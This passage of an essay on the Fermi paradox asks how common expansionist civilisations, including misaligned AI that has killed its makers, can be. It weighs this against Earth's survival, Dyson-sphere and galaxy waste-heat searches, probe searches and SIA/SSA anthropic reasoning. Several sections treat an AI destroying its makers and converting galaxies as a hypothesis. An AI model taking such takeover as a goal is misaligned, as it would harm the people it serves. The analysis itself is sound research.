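The result depends little on the assumption that infection is permanent. Even if galaxies recovered after the machines had gone and could produce new planets and new life, the Earth would still have had to escape every expander since it formed. The number of arrivals rises so steeply with time that about nine tenths of all those expected would have come within the past 4.5 billion years. The result would change much more if expanders stopped spreading. If each one died out everywhere after a billion years, expanders would have to be more than a hundred times as common to have reached as many galaxies.

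A late start would also help to explain the silence. If no civilisation began expanding until two billion years ago, and each spread at a tenth of the speed of light, there would have to be about one per 4,000 galaxies for them to have filled half the universe by now. But then we would have to explain why none started earlier, since rocky planets had already existed for billions of years by that time.

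Each of these changes on its own still leaves expanders very rare. Several at once could weaken the result much further, and a physical barrier to travel between galaxies would remove most of it, because only the Milky Way would then count.

### A limit on every kind of expander

The model gives a rough limit if we reject any rate that would have given our galaxy less than a one in twenty chance of remaining untouched, so *X* cannot be more than about 3. If expanders never leave their own galaxies, the average galaxy can have produced up to three expanders. If they spread between galaxies at a tenth of the speed of light, the limit is about one per 230,000 galaxies, which is almost 700,000 times stricter. Near the speed of light, it is about one per 230 million galaxies.

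These limits depend on treating our galaxy's survival as evidence, as Thomas would. Anyone who regards that survival as only a selection effect can accept the model but not the limits.

If the limits are sound, they apply to the number of civilisations multiplied by the share that become expanders. The table uses the limit for a tenth of the speed of light.

| Civilisations that have reached our stage | Largest share that can have become expanders |
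|---|---|
| 1,000 per galaxy | 1 in 230 million |
| 1 per galaxy | 1 in 230,000 |
| 1 per 1,000 galaxies | 1 in 230 |
| 1 per 230,000 galaxies or fewer | no limit |

People who think civilisations are rare can easily accept the stricter limit. It requires civilisations to be almost six orders of magnitude rarer, and the uncertainty about the origin of life is far larger than that. The limit is much harder to accept for people who think civilisations are common but never spread, because whatever holds them back has to work in hundreds of thousands of galaxies.

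The limit covers living settlers, aligned AI that settles galaxies for its makers, and misaligned AI that settles them after killing its makers. It does not cover an AI that destroys its makers but does not expand, or probes that leave the planets they visit intact. If there have been a thousand civilisations per galaxy, the many that kept control of their machines must have failed to expand almost as reliably as those that lost control. Making AI safe could not explain that failure, since a civilisation with safe AI could still send out probes.

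## What searches for machine civilisations have covered and found

The limits on expanders so far come from the Earth's survival, which some people refuse to count as evidence. Telescope searches avoid this dispute, because people could live on a planet with machines visible in its night sky. But finding nothing is strong evidence against such machines only if the search would probably have detected them.

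### Why working machines glow

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed looking for civilisations by their waste heat. A civilisation that wanted more energy than a planet receives could surround a star with collectors. Astronomers call any such arrangement a Dyson sphere, even if it is a swarm of separate satellites.

The collectors cannot keep the energy, because almost anything a machine does with it, from computing to smelting, turns it into heat that must be released. If a shell built around the Sun from all of Mercury absorbed all the sunlight and released none, it would warm by about a degree every second and boil away within hours. A machine could beam some energy away with lasers, but Wright and colleagues treat the amount lost this way as negligible.

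A shell at a steady temperature radiates as much power as it absorbs. If the star's output is *L* and the shell's radius is *d*, then

4π*d*<sup>2</sup>*σT*<sup>4</sup> = *L*

where *T* is the temperature of the shell and *σ* is a constant of nature. The Sun's output is 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts. At the Earth's distance of 150 million kilometres, *T* comes to 394 degrees above absolute zero (394 K), or about 121 °C. Sunlight is strongest at a wavelength of half a micrometre, while a shell this warm shines most strongly at about seven, in the mid-infrared.

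Even a partial swarm should therefore stand out. If collectors at 300 K caught a tenth of the light of a star like the Sun, the star would look only 10 per cent dimmer. But at wavelengths longer than ten micrometres, where a bare star emits less than a thousandth of its power, it would look about a hundred times as bright as it would without the collectors.

Machines could make their heat harder to find by running colder, but they would need far more material. Temperature falls with the square root of distance, so a shell at 50 K would have to be 62 times as far out as the Earth and would have nearly 4,000 times the area of a shell at the Earth's distance.

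### Stars with too much infrared

The largest search for individual Dyson spheres is Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) started with five million stars and combined distances from the European satellite Gaia with infrared measurements from a ground-based survey and NASA's WISE satellite. They compared each star's brightness at different wavelengths with models of swarms that caught at least a tenth of the star's light and had temperatures between 100 and 700 K.

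| Requirement | Stars left |
|---|---|
| Within about 1,000 light years | 5 million |
| Detected at 12 and 22 micrometres | 320,000 |
| Brightness fits a star with a swarm | 11,243 |
| Not inside a glowing dust cloud | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth or of unreliable data | 5,137 |
| Clear infrared signal | 368 |
| No problem visible in the images | 7 |

The seven candidates, labelled A to G, are all red dwarfs. Their extra infrared equals 3 to 16 per cent of each star's light.

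Dust around a young star can produce such an excess, but these stars do not seem to be young. In the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) found that the seven stars, and three similar ones they added, have the masses, sizes and surface gravities of ordinary mature red dwarfs. They took spectra of five of the ten, and none showed the strong hydrogen emission of a star still drawing in gas.

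The likely explanation is galaxies behind the stars. WISE blurs together anything within about six arcseconds at 12 micrometres and about twelve at 22 micrometres (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2024) reports radio sources close to candidates A, B and G and proposes that they are dust-obscured galaxies. In the hottest galaxies of this type, a giant black hole heats thick dust. Such a galaxy is faint in visible light and bright at the wavelengths where a Dyson sphere would glow.

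Sharper radio images confirmed this for G in 2025. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) then checked the remaining stars against archived images. It found a probable galaxy close to the infrared source at B and another at C. The radio source at A has the spectrum of an active galaxy but lies too close to the star to tell apart from it. D, E and F showed no clear contamination.

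The James Webb Space Telescope has since observed two of those three, D and E. In the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) report that each has a galaxy about one arcsecond away. A swarm that fitted the WISE data would have been less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, so neither galaxy can be such a swarm. Where the team could measure the stars separately from the galaxies, they found no infrared excess.

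That leaves only F without evidence of a galaxy. Its infrared signal is among the weakest of the seven, and D and E also showed no sign of a galaxy until Webb observed them, so F probably has one behind it too.

Suazo and colleagues had expected such alignments to explain few of the candidates. A suitable galaxy should lie within 3.25 arcseconds of about 12 stars in a million. They applied this rate only to the stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives a handful of alignments. Zackrisson and colleagues object that some stars may have entered that group only because a galaxy behind them made them seem brighter. Applying the rate to all five million stars gives about 60 alignments, though other steps in the search should have removed many of those.

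This search cannot show that the other stars have no machines. A machine using one per cent of the Sun's light would have almost 200 billion times humanity's present power, but the models require at least 10 per cent. Suazo and colleagues also rejected 328 of the last 368 stars because another source overlapped them, and one of those stars could have had a swarm.

Their 2022 study of more than 100 million stars gives a firmer limit. In the most favourable case, at most one star in 100,000 has a Dyson sphere. The Milky Way has about a hundred billion stars, so around a million could still be enclosed. The limit is strong evidence against a machine that encloses every star it reaches, including one that had filled much of the galaxy but missed the Sun, but it is little evidence against a machine that encloses only a few stars.

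### Galaxies that give off too much heat

A swarm around one star in another galaxy would be too faint to see, but swarms around most of its stars would change the colour of the whole galaxy. In 2015 Wright and colleagues reported the results of G-HAT (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technology), a search that used WISE data on about 100,000 galaxies. The only earlier published search of this kind had covered 163.

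The researchers found no galaxy turning more than 85 per cent of its starlight into waste heat at temperatures between 100 and 600 K. Fifty galaxies gave off enough infrared to be turning more than 50 per cent of their starlight into waste heat, but these are probably natural galaxies in which dust glows around many newborn stars. The calculation counted that dust as machinery, so the share of starlight that machines could be using is smaller. The researchers also checked 1,732 hydrogen sources from radio surveys for galaxies with all their stars enclosed. None was both bright in the infrared and dark in visible light, as such a galaxy would be.

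The limit is looser for machines that do not run on starlight. Machines powered by matter falling into black holes, for example, could be using up to 5.7 times as much power as all the galaxy's stars give off.

Later searches have traded off the number of galaxies covered against sensitivity. In one described by Wright and colleagues, the astronomer Brian Lacki looked in 2016 for entire galaxies hidden behind screens only slightly warmer than the radiation that fills space. He found none among about three million galaxies, and could have detected a hidden galaxy like the Milky Way up to 2.3 billion light years away. But this rules out only galaxies that machines have enclosed completely in extremely cold screens.

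Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, set a much lower threshold for about 20,000 nearby galaxies. They concluded that at most one in roughly 6,200 could be turning more than 21 per cent of the starlight of a galaxy like ours into heat at 300 K. Wright and colleagues object that this method assumes every galaxy produces the same amount of starlight. It also leaves out galaxies with the infrared colours of active black holes or rapid star formation, which a galaxy full of machines might share.

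Their own search, published in August 2026, covered only 129 galaxies but examined each at up to 24 wavelengths, from the ultraviolet to the mid-infrared. The visible and ultraviolet light shows roughly how much heat the dust should give off, so they could look for any excess. To test the method, they added simulated swarms to the data in 1,419 trials. They could detect a swarm that used 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight in an old, quiet galaxy, but in a spiral that was still forming stars, the swarm had to use about 20 per cent. They could explain the light from all 129 galaxies without a swarm.

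| Search | Galaxies | What it could detect | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-HAT (2015) | 100,000 | More than 85% of starlight turned into heat at 100–600 K | None |
| Lacki (2016) | 3 million | A whole galaxy enclosed and kept close to 3 K | None |
| Huang and colleagues (2026) | 20,000 | More than 21% of a standard galaxy's starlight turned into heat at 300 K | None |
| Wright and colleagues (2026) | 129 | 4–5% in quiet galaxies, about 20% in star-forming ones | None |

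Natural dust is the main obstacle here, as it was for the seven stars. The galaxy M77 has a bright, dusty black hole at its centre. Almost all the galaxy's excess infrared can be explained by a swarm of machines using 18 per cent of the starlight, or, if the model excludes machines, by hot dust around the black hole. When Wright and colleagues left out the centre of the galaxy, the estimate fell to 10 per cent, with an error large enough to include zero. Machines around ordinary stars should be spread out as the stars are, so the concentration of excess infrared at the centre suggests that it comes from dust around the black hole.

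If expanders never leave their own galaxies, the Earth's survival allows up to three of them per galaxy. G-HAT looked only for expanders that use nearly all of their galaxy's starlight. It found none in 100,000 galaxies, which lowers the limit for such expanders to about three per 100,000 galaxies. This limit doesn't depend on counting our own survival as evidence. Partly settled galaxies should hardly affect it, because settlement is so quick compared with a galaxy's age that nearly every galaxy should be either untouched or full.

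G-HAT adds much less if expanders travel between galaxies. The Earth's survival, for those who accept it as evidence, already implies a stricter limit on how common expanders are. Olson also expects the nearest visible expander to be hundreds of millions or billions of light years away, so we should expect a survey of nearby galaxies to find none.

Machines might also fill a galaxy without using much of its light. A small number of very bright, short-lived stars produce most of that light, while small, dim stars are far more numerous and last much longer. A machine planning for the distant future might enclose the dim stars first. But a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to leave the bright ones burning, so the larger surveys should still have detected one that had finished converting its galaxy.

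### Searching the Solar System

Telescopes cannot detect ten-kilogram probes like Ivliev's around other stars. We could find one only if it entered the solar system, and even then with difficulty. A ten-metre object reflects about 10,000 times less sunlight than a kilometre-wide asteroid of the same material. Sunlight weakens on the way out to an object and again on the way back, so brightness falls with the fourth power of distance. The ten-metre object would therefore have to be ten times closer than the asteroid to look equally bright, and a one-metre object about 32 times closer.

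Nobody has searched the asteroid belt for objects that small, and no telescope could see one buried on the Moon. Ivliev argues that the lack of artefacts counts against old civilisations nearby, even ones that expanded quietly, because at least a few of their probes should be here. This argument would hold if we had searched thoroughly. But if past searches had only a one per cent chance of finding a probe, their failure to find one is almost no evidence that there are none.

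Ellery asks what traces self-replicating probes would leave. A probe needs raw materials to copy itself, so it should head for star systems rich in metals and other heavy elements. Once in our solar system, it could mine asteroids, but Ellery thinks the remains would be hard to tell from the results of natural processes. The Moon would make a better factory site and might also preserve better evidence.

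A factory there would need power, and Ellery suggests that a probe could use lunar materials to build nuclear reactors similar to Magnox, an early British design. When atoms split in a reactor, some of the products end up as neodymium-144 and barium-137. The ratio of thorium-232 to either of these should therefore be abnormal where a reactor had run. Thorium-232 has a half-life of 14 billion years, and the other two hardly decay at all, so the evidence could outlast the machinery. It would not be conclusive alone, since reactors can also form naturally, as they did in uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, about two billion years ago.

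Ellery also proposes that a probe might bury a gift on the Moon in exchange for the resources it took, perhaps a machine that could build almost anything. Only a species with enough technology could find it. This idea assumes that the sender is interested in trade. The reactor test does not depend on the sender's motives, so it is more useful in looking for machines that escaped their makers. But it assumes that the probe used nuclear power and stopped at the Moon. It would miss a machine that ran on sunlight and used only asteroids.

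A buried reactor would show that some machines can cross interstellar space and then stop without using everything they can reach. This would make hidden machines more plausible.

### Radio and lasers

The best-known searches listen for radio signals. Breakthrough Listen, one of the largest, originally counted 1,327 stars as observed in one of its surveys. But a radio telescope also picks up anything behind its target, and a recount that included every star in view from the Gaia catalogue raised the total to 288,315. According to Wright and colleagues, a similar count found 143,024 galaxies in 469 of the project's fields.

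The larger number of stars is still only about one in 350,000 of those in the Milky Way. A search of many stars can also miss most of the possible signals, because it covers the wrong frequencies, listens at the wrong time or isn't sensitive enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that a search covered a tenth of the plausible frequencies and each transmitter pointed our way for one hour a month. A brief observation of the right star would then have about one chance in 7,000 of catching the signal, and the whole search would have covered about one part in 2.5 billion of the possibilities across the galaxy.

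Searches for lasers look for very short flashes or light of an unnaturally pure colour. They have similar problems with timing and sensitivity, and a laser beam is also much narrower than most radio beams, so fewer observers would be in a position to see it. If a machine used a ten-metre mirror to send infrared laser light to a star ten light years away, the beam would be only about 23 million kilometres wide when it arrived, much narrower than the orbit of Mercury, and it would be invisible to anyone outside it.

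A machine that doesn't want to talk has no reason to aim a signal at us. Its probes might need to communicate with one another, but they could use narrow beams or work without instructions. We might still pick up leaked radio signals. Ren and colleagues looked for them at candidate G and found none coming from the star, though a swarm could also be radio-quiet. Radio and laser searches are therefore mostly evidence about civilisations that want to be heard, which might not include an expansionist AI.

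### How much remains possible

The evidence is strongest against the machines that would use the most energy.

| Scenario | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Milky Way fully converted | Excluded | The Earth and the stars around it are intact |
| A nearby galaxy fully converted | Excluded for about 100,000 galaxies | None turns more than 85% of its starlight into warm waste heat |
| A distant galaxy fully converted | Constrained | Lacki's search reached far enough, but only for extremely cold machinery |
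| Part of a galaxy's starlight in use | Constrained | Sensitive searches have covered few galaxies or relied on rough assumptions |
| A few stars enclosed in the Milky Way | Constrained | Around a million enclosed stars could still have escaped notice |
| Sparse working probes | Untested | They are too small and use too little energy |
| Dormant artefacts | Untested | Hardly anyone has looked for objects or traces of this size |

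Existing data could soon improve the entries for galaxies. Wright and colleagues plan to apply their method to about ten million galaxies that telescopes have already measured in the infrared. Fitting each galaxy currently takes days of computer time, but a neural network could do it in about 0.02 seconds and finish all of them in just over two days. Ten million evenly spread galaxies would fill a sphere about two billion light years in radius. Some of Olson's models predict a visible expander within that distance, so finding none would be some evidence against those models. The result will depend on how well the method works with fewer wavelengths.

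SPHEREx, a NASA telescope in orbit, measures the whole sky in 102 infrared colours every six months. Its data will give a better estimate of each galaxy's normal starlight and make very hot swarms easier to find. PRIMA, a proposed space telescope, would detect longer wavelengths and so could reveal swarms colder than about 150 K. It would also help astronomers separate waste heat from the glow of natural dust.

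Searches for enclosed stars most need a sharper infrared survey. PRIMA could cover about a quarter of the sky in the 2030s, at a resolution of about five arcseconds at its shorter wavelengths. GREX-PLUS, another proposed telescope, would reach one or two arcseconds, close to the separation between D or E and the galaxy behind it. Until then, Zackrisson and colleagues recommend checking early in any search whether a star's infrared comes from slightly to one side of its visible light. This check reveals many background galaxies, although it found no offset for D and only a marginal one for E.

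None of these telescopes would find a small, dormant probe in the Solar System. Testing Ellery's idea would mean measuring isotope ratios in lunar rock, and Crawford's suggested search for specks of artificial alloy would require careful study of lunar soil.

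## How the rules for reasoning from one's own existence change the answer

Telescopes and lunar soil might reveal alien machines, but not how many civilisations reached our stage and then vanished without a trace. Some philosophers think our own existence is evidence about that number, though they disagree about how to reason from it. Depending on the rule used, the absence of any sign of aliens can be weak or overwhelming evidence about expansionist AI.

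Suppose two theories are equally likely. A single civilisation reaches our stage under the first, and a hundred do under the second, each as populous as ours. You know only that you live in a civilisation at this stage.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you weight each world by the number of observers in it who could be you, which raises the odds of the crowded world from even to 100 to 1. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the actual observers in some reference class. If that class contains only people in civilisations at our stage, a random draw produces someone at our stage in either world, so the odds stay even.

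The answer depends on which observers the reference class includes. Suppose the lone civilisation settles its galaxy and its descendants outnumber it by 999 to one, while all hundred civilisations in the crowded world die out at our stage. If the class includes descendants, only one in a thousand observers in the first world lives at our stage, compared with all observers in the second. The fact that we live at this stage then favours the crowded world by 1,000 to 1.

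| Rule | One civilisation | A hundred civilisations |
|---|---|---|
| Before applying a rule | 50% | 50% |
| SIA | 1% | 99% |
| SSA, counting only people at our stage | 50% | 50% |
| SSA, counting descendants as well | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The last row is a version of the Doomsday argument, according to which we should expect few people to come after us because we would otherwise be unusually early. If unconscious machines had settled the galaxy instead, there would be no later observers to count and the odds would stay even. So under SSA, our expectations for the future can depend on whether a paperclip maximiser would have experiences. There is no agreed way to choose the reference class.

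Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* describes a thought experiment from John Leslie and Nick Bostrom that shows how SIA avoids the Doomsday argument. God tosses a fair coin, then puts ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under SIA, the odds start at 100 to 1 for tails because a hundred times as many people exist if the coin landed tails. But in that case only one person in a hundred is in the first ten rooms, so the odds end up even. Under SSA, with everyone in the rooms as the reference class, the odds start even and end at 100 to 1 for heads.

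A third rule, Radford Neal's full non-indexical conditioning, needs no reference class. It weights each world by the chance that someone in it has exactly your memories. More civilisations make such a person more likely, so the rule usually agrees with SIA. The two disagree when the universe is so large that someone with your memories is bound to exist anyway. Xu calls the rule self-undermining because it works only if you have no duplicates but leads you to expect a great many.

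### How SIA puts the filter ahead of us

*SIA doomsday* (Grace, 2010) applies SIA to the Great Filter. In its example, three possible worlds have populations of 1, 1 and 3 at our stage, and only in the third does the filter come after that stage. If the worlds start out equally likely, SIA gives the third a probability of 60 per cent. Grace points out that with realistic numbers of planets, the third world's population at our stage would be enormous, making a filter ahead of us nearly certain.

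Applying SIA may overturn even a very strong belief that the filter is behind us. In a passage that Xu quotes, Grace imagines someone who gives a one-in-a-billion chance that half of the filter lies ahead, and otherwise expects at most one power of ten of it ahead. Grace writes that after applying SIA, this person should be fairly confident that the large future filter exists. If the whole filter is 24 powers of ten, putting twelve of them ahead of us instead of one makes civilisations at our stage 10<sup>11</sup> times as common. That turns odds of a billion to one against into about a hundred to one in favour.

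Grace (2010) compared all three rules in the undergraduate thesis *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*. At most one can be correct, but SIA and full non-indexical conditioning both reliably imply that people have underestimated the risk of extinction. SSA usually does too, though not with every choice of parameters. If the reference class includes our possible descendants, SSA favours a large future filter for the same reason as in the Doomsday argument. If it includes simpler creatures from earlier stages, SSA favours a small past filter, since a large one would leave few observers at our stage compared with theirs. A class that contains only civilisations like ours has neither effect.

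Hanson noted that a larger filter gets a larger boost. The choice of rule matters because, although all three can shift the estimate in the same direction, they differ greatly in how far they shift it, and for AI the size of the shift matters more than the direction.

### What this does to expansionist AI

*SIA says AI is no big threat* argues that an expansionist AI cannot be the filter that SIA implies is ahead of us, and that SIA counts strongly against humanity ever building such an AI.

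Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, worked out how strongly. Let *γ* be the rate at which civilisations reach our stage and *q* the share of them that go on to expand, so that expanders arise at the rate *γq*. The Earth's survival limits the product, but not *γ* alone. If *q* is a hundred times smaller, civilisations at our stage can be a hundred times as common before expanders leave them no room. SIA gives weight in proportion to their number, so the smaller *q* gains a factor of a hundred. Whatever probabilities *P*(*q*) you began with, SIA changes them to

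*P*(*q*) ÷ *q*

rescaled to add up to 1. The result assumes that *γ* could lie almost anywhere across many powers of ten, with each power equally likely.

Suppose you think *q* is equally likely to be one in two or one in 200, and that half of all expanders are machines that overthrew their makers. The chance that humanity will build such a machine is then about 12.6 per cent. SIA makes the lower value of *q* a hundred times as likely as the higher one, which lowers the chance to about 0.5 per cent.

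Nearly all of the reassurance comes from SIA, because without it the silence barely changes the chance of building the machine. If *γ* could lie anywhere in a range of 100 powers of ten, and the silence leaves the lowest 50 open when *q* is one in two, it leaves the lowest 52 open when *q* is one in 200. The lower value of *q* then becomes only 1.04 times as likely as the higher one, and that chance falls from 12.6 to 12.4 per cent.

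The reassurance also applies only to machines that spread. Olson and Ord break *q* into the chances of getting past several independent obstacles, such as surviving until expansion is possible and then choosing to expand. They find that SIA lowers each of these chances, provided all civilisations face the obstacles. An AI that killed its makers and then broke down, or stayed on its planet, would be one of the obstacles, so SIA makes such an AI more likely.

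In their model, a survey that finds no expanders would not change the estimate of *q*. Humanity could recover its original estimate only by starting to expand, and by then the answer would be of little use.

### Why SIA can favour machines we do not see

Kipping uses SIA to reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that destructive expanders probably exist. In the model of how they fill the universe, expanders arise at a rate *λ*, and the share of galaxies they have not reached is *e*<sup>−*kλ*</sup>, where *k* depends on their speed and how long they have had. Kipping supposes that civilisations like ours arise in proportion to *λ*, because the same conditions produce both. The number of them living today in untouched galaxies is then proportional to

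*λe*<sup>−*kλ*</sup>

Few civilisations arise if *λ* is very small, and there is little room for more to arise if it is very large. The expression's derivative with respect to *λ* is (1 − *kλ*)*e*<sup>−*kλ*</sup>, so the expression peaks when *kλ* = 1. Expanders then hold 1 − 1/*e* of all galaxies, or about 63 per cent.

| *kλ* | Galaxies held by expanders | Civilisations like ours, compared with the peak |
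|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 25% |
| 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 3 | 95% | 41% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.1% |

For expanders that travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could have started 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, the peak is at about one expander per 700,000 galaxies.

Under SIA, a universe without expanders is puzzling, even though an empty sky naturally suggests that there are few or none. If nothing ever suppressed civilisations, SIA would favour a universe crowded with them, and we should have noticed. Expanders that prevent most civilisations from arising, but have not reached us, would explain why we see so few. Kipping describes this as tacit support and cautions that other mechanisms could have the same effect. The argument resembles the physicist Steven Weinberg's successful prediction of the cosmological constant from the values that would allow life to exist.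 Kipping calls the analogy structural because the rate of expanders, unlike the constant, does not pose a known theoretical problem.

The two results disagree because Kipping ties the number of civilisations to the number of expanders, which amounts to fixing *q*. If *q* can vary, SIA favours hypotheses in which civilisations are common and almost never expand over those in which they expand and crowd each other out. SIA supports the existence of unseen expanders only if one already believes that a substantial share of civilisations must become expanders.

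Kipping also considers counting moments of experience over all of time, instead of the civilisations that exist today. In a universe where matter governs the expansion, ten times as many expanders would fill it in about a third of the time, but about three times as many observers would have lived by then. This favours a high rate of expanders, with other civilisations around us now and expanders soon filling the universe. The estimate is rough because it ignores how long stars last and how star formation declines.

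Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), our existence is much weaker evidence about how common expanders are. Young civilisations arise only in galaxies that expanders haven't reached, so a young civilisation picked at random will be in such a galaxy whether expanders are rare or almost everywhere. The earlier dispute about the anthropic shadow, over whether the Earth's survival is evidence against expanders, depends largely on this choice of rule. Someone who uses SSA needs other evidence, such as the date at which we live or what telescopes show.

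### Forecasts for the sky and for our future

Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, used SIA to make predictions that telescopes could check. He assumes that all expanders travel at the same speed *v* and visibly change every galaxy they reach. He first treats every power of ten for the rate at which expanders appear as equally likely, then weights each rate by the number of civilisations like ours it allows.

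The result is simple. After the weighting, one expander on average should have reached a typical galaxy by now. Light fills a sphere 1/*v*<sup>3</sup> times as large as the machines do, with *v* as a fraction of the speed of light, so the number of expanders we should expect to see is

1/*v*<sup>3</sup> − 1

and the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − *v*<sup>3</sup>. The same weighting makes every filled share of the universe, from none to all of it, equally likely today.

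Olson also gives a formula for how much of the universe expanders will eventually fill if a complete search of the sky finds none. The last column of the table applies it.

| Speed | Chance that one is in view | Number expected in view | Share filled in the end, if a full search finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1*c* | 99.9% | 999 | 14% |
| 0.3*c* | 97% | 36 | 82% |
| 0.5*c* | 88% | 7 | 95% |
| 0.8*c* | 49% | 1 | 99% |
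| 0.9*c* | 27% | 0.4 | 99% |

If expanders travel at less than about 80 per cent of the speed of light, then, SIA makes it more likely than not that we can see one. To get similar odds from SSA, Olson would have to assume that humanity arrived between one and two standard deviations later than average. Searches so far have not looked closely enough at distant galaxies to refute the prediction. But even a full search that found nothing would not show that we are safe from fast-moving expanders, because most of their expansion would still be to come.

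SIA also favours slow travel, since slow expanders leave more room for civilisations like ours. Olson and Ord imagine someone who thinks the top practical speed is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent of the speed of light. SIA favours the lower speed by 729 to 1, so they suggest that progress towards fast spacecraft would be evidence against SIA and the pessimism about human survival that comes with it. Their formula also accounts for searches for expanders, which weakens this test. If existing data would have revealed one expander in a hundred, the odds drop to 67 to 1, and if one in ten, to about 7 to 1. They leave open what fraction of expanders existing data would have revealed.

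In *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, Finnveden (2019) asked how much of the universe would be left for us. The model uses estimates of when Earth-like planets formed and assumes that a civilisation takes about 4.5 billion years to appear on one, give or take a billion. The civilisation's probes travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light and stop every 300 million years to regain speed. On these assumptions, civilisations on about 1.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> planets could have reached us by now. None has, but under SIA, civilisations are more likely to be as common as that fact allows. Together these give a median estimate of one intergalactic civilisation for every 2.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> planets.

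Finnveden then simulated their spread among about 400 billion galaxies, represented by about 100,000 points. On average, by the time probes from Earth arrived, other civilisations had taken 95 per cent of the region we could reach. They would eventually have taken 64 per cent of the remaining 5 per cent if humanity had never set out. That 64 per cent figure stayed between about 50 and 80 per cent when Finnveden changed the speed, the dates of planet formation and the time life takes to become intelligent.

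These figures depend on excluding worlds where almost no civilisations expand. Finnveden assumes that at least one civilisation in 10,000 expands, and acknowledges that SIA would otherwise put a lot of weight on a very large late filter. If interstellar travel were impossible, civilisations could be more than a trillion times as common as in the model's median case, even when that case uses the smallest share of expanders allowed. The 95 per cent forecast therefore applies to someone who is already sure that expansion is possible.

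Tristan Cook's replication of the grabby aliens model for the Center on Long-Term Risk varies more assumptions at once. Its eight uncertain parameters include the number and difficulty of the hard steps, how long planets stay habitable, the speed of expansion and the share of civilisations that expand (assumed to be at least one in 100). Cook ran the model with three sets of starting assumptions and took into account that humanity appeared about 4.5 billion years into the Earth's habitable life and sees no expanders. The table gives the resulting probability that we are alone in the observable universe.

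| Rule | Life assumed easier | Middle assumptions | Life assumed harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, counting only civilisations that have not expanded | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| SSA, counting all observers | 64% | 85% | 92% |

The starting assumptions affect the answer under SSA but hardly change it under SIA. In the scenario that best fits the evidence under SIA, about one civilisation in 40 becomes an expander. About 7,000 expanders arise in a volume the size of the observable universe, and they already occupy about 22 per cent of it. Even so, we should not expect to see one for another 1.5 billion years.

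Cook traces the conflict with the original grabby aliens model to its inconsistent choice of reference class. When Hanson and colleagues estimated the number of hard steps, they compared the Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long. To show that humanity is early, they compared it with civilisations on all planets, including planets that stay habitable for far longer. Humanity no longer looks especially early if the narrow class is used throughout. If the wide class is used instead, the date at which we appeared is evidence for few hard steps, which also makes us less early. Cook later accepted that biology might give other reasons to believe in many hard steps, which would restore part of the argument.

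### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA involves two physical theories that the evidence supports equally. One implies a universe with a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the larger universe is already a trillion times as likely. If they run it anyway, with a one in a million chance of error, and the result favours the smaller universe, the philosopher should still, under SIA, give odds of about a million to one in favour of the larger.

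The same reasoning can apply to open questions in astronomy. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* argues that a universe in which life can travel between stars would have a billion times as many civilisations, so we probably live in such a universe. Many planets in our galaxy should then have life, which makes the Fermi paradox harder to resolve. But it is hard to believe that anyone could learn whether microbes survive the journey by reasoning alone.

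Olson replies that SIA favours more civilisations in exactly our position, at this date and in an untouched galaxy, rather than simply more life. Too many expanders would prevent such civilisations. The rates SIA predicts are tiny, but Olson also finds their precision suspicious. SIA narrows any initial uncertainty, even one spanning 10<sup>122</sup> powers of ten, to about three powers of ten. The main predictions also don't depend on the history of planet formation. Olson considers SIA the weakest part of the argument and would not be surprised if another rule suited cosmology better.

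This partly answers the objection, because the philosopher can no longer demand an unlimited number of observers. The objection still applies to *q*, because SIA shifts the odds there by a factor of a hundred without any evidence about how AI behaves.

### Infinite worlds

Many cosmologists think the universe may be infinite. If it is, a world with one civilisation per galaxy and a world with one per million galaxies both contain infinitely many civilisations, so SIA cannot compare the two worlds by the ratio of their observers. SSA has a similar problem, since there is no standard way to draw at random from an infinite class.

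Finnveden and Cook both handle infinite cases by counting the civilisations in a very large but finite region, so that only their density matters, not their total number. This is enough to compare theories about how often life begins or how often civilisations expand, which is all these models need. The method is still a convention, because Finnveden knows of no theory that handles infinite cases well in practice and carries over the finite results in the hope that philosophers will one day justify them.

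### If most observers are simulated

A more damaging objection to the argument about AI accepts SIA and draws a further conclusion from it. Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least one of three things is true: civilisations like ours almost never reach technological maturity, mature civilisations almost never run many simulations of their past, or we almost certainly live in such a simulation. SIA favours whichever possibility contains the most people who could be us, and simulations could contain vastly more of them than planets do.

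In one hypothetical world, a million civilisations reach our stage and none expands. In another, only one reaches our stage, but it spreads through many galaxies and simulates a trillion civilisations that look just like ours from the inside. SIA favours the second world by about a million to one. Under SIA, even someone who thought there was only one chance in a thousand that simulated people would be conscious would favour the second world by about a thousand to one.

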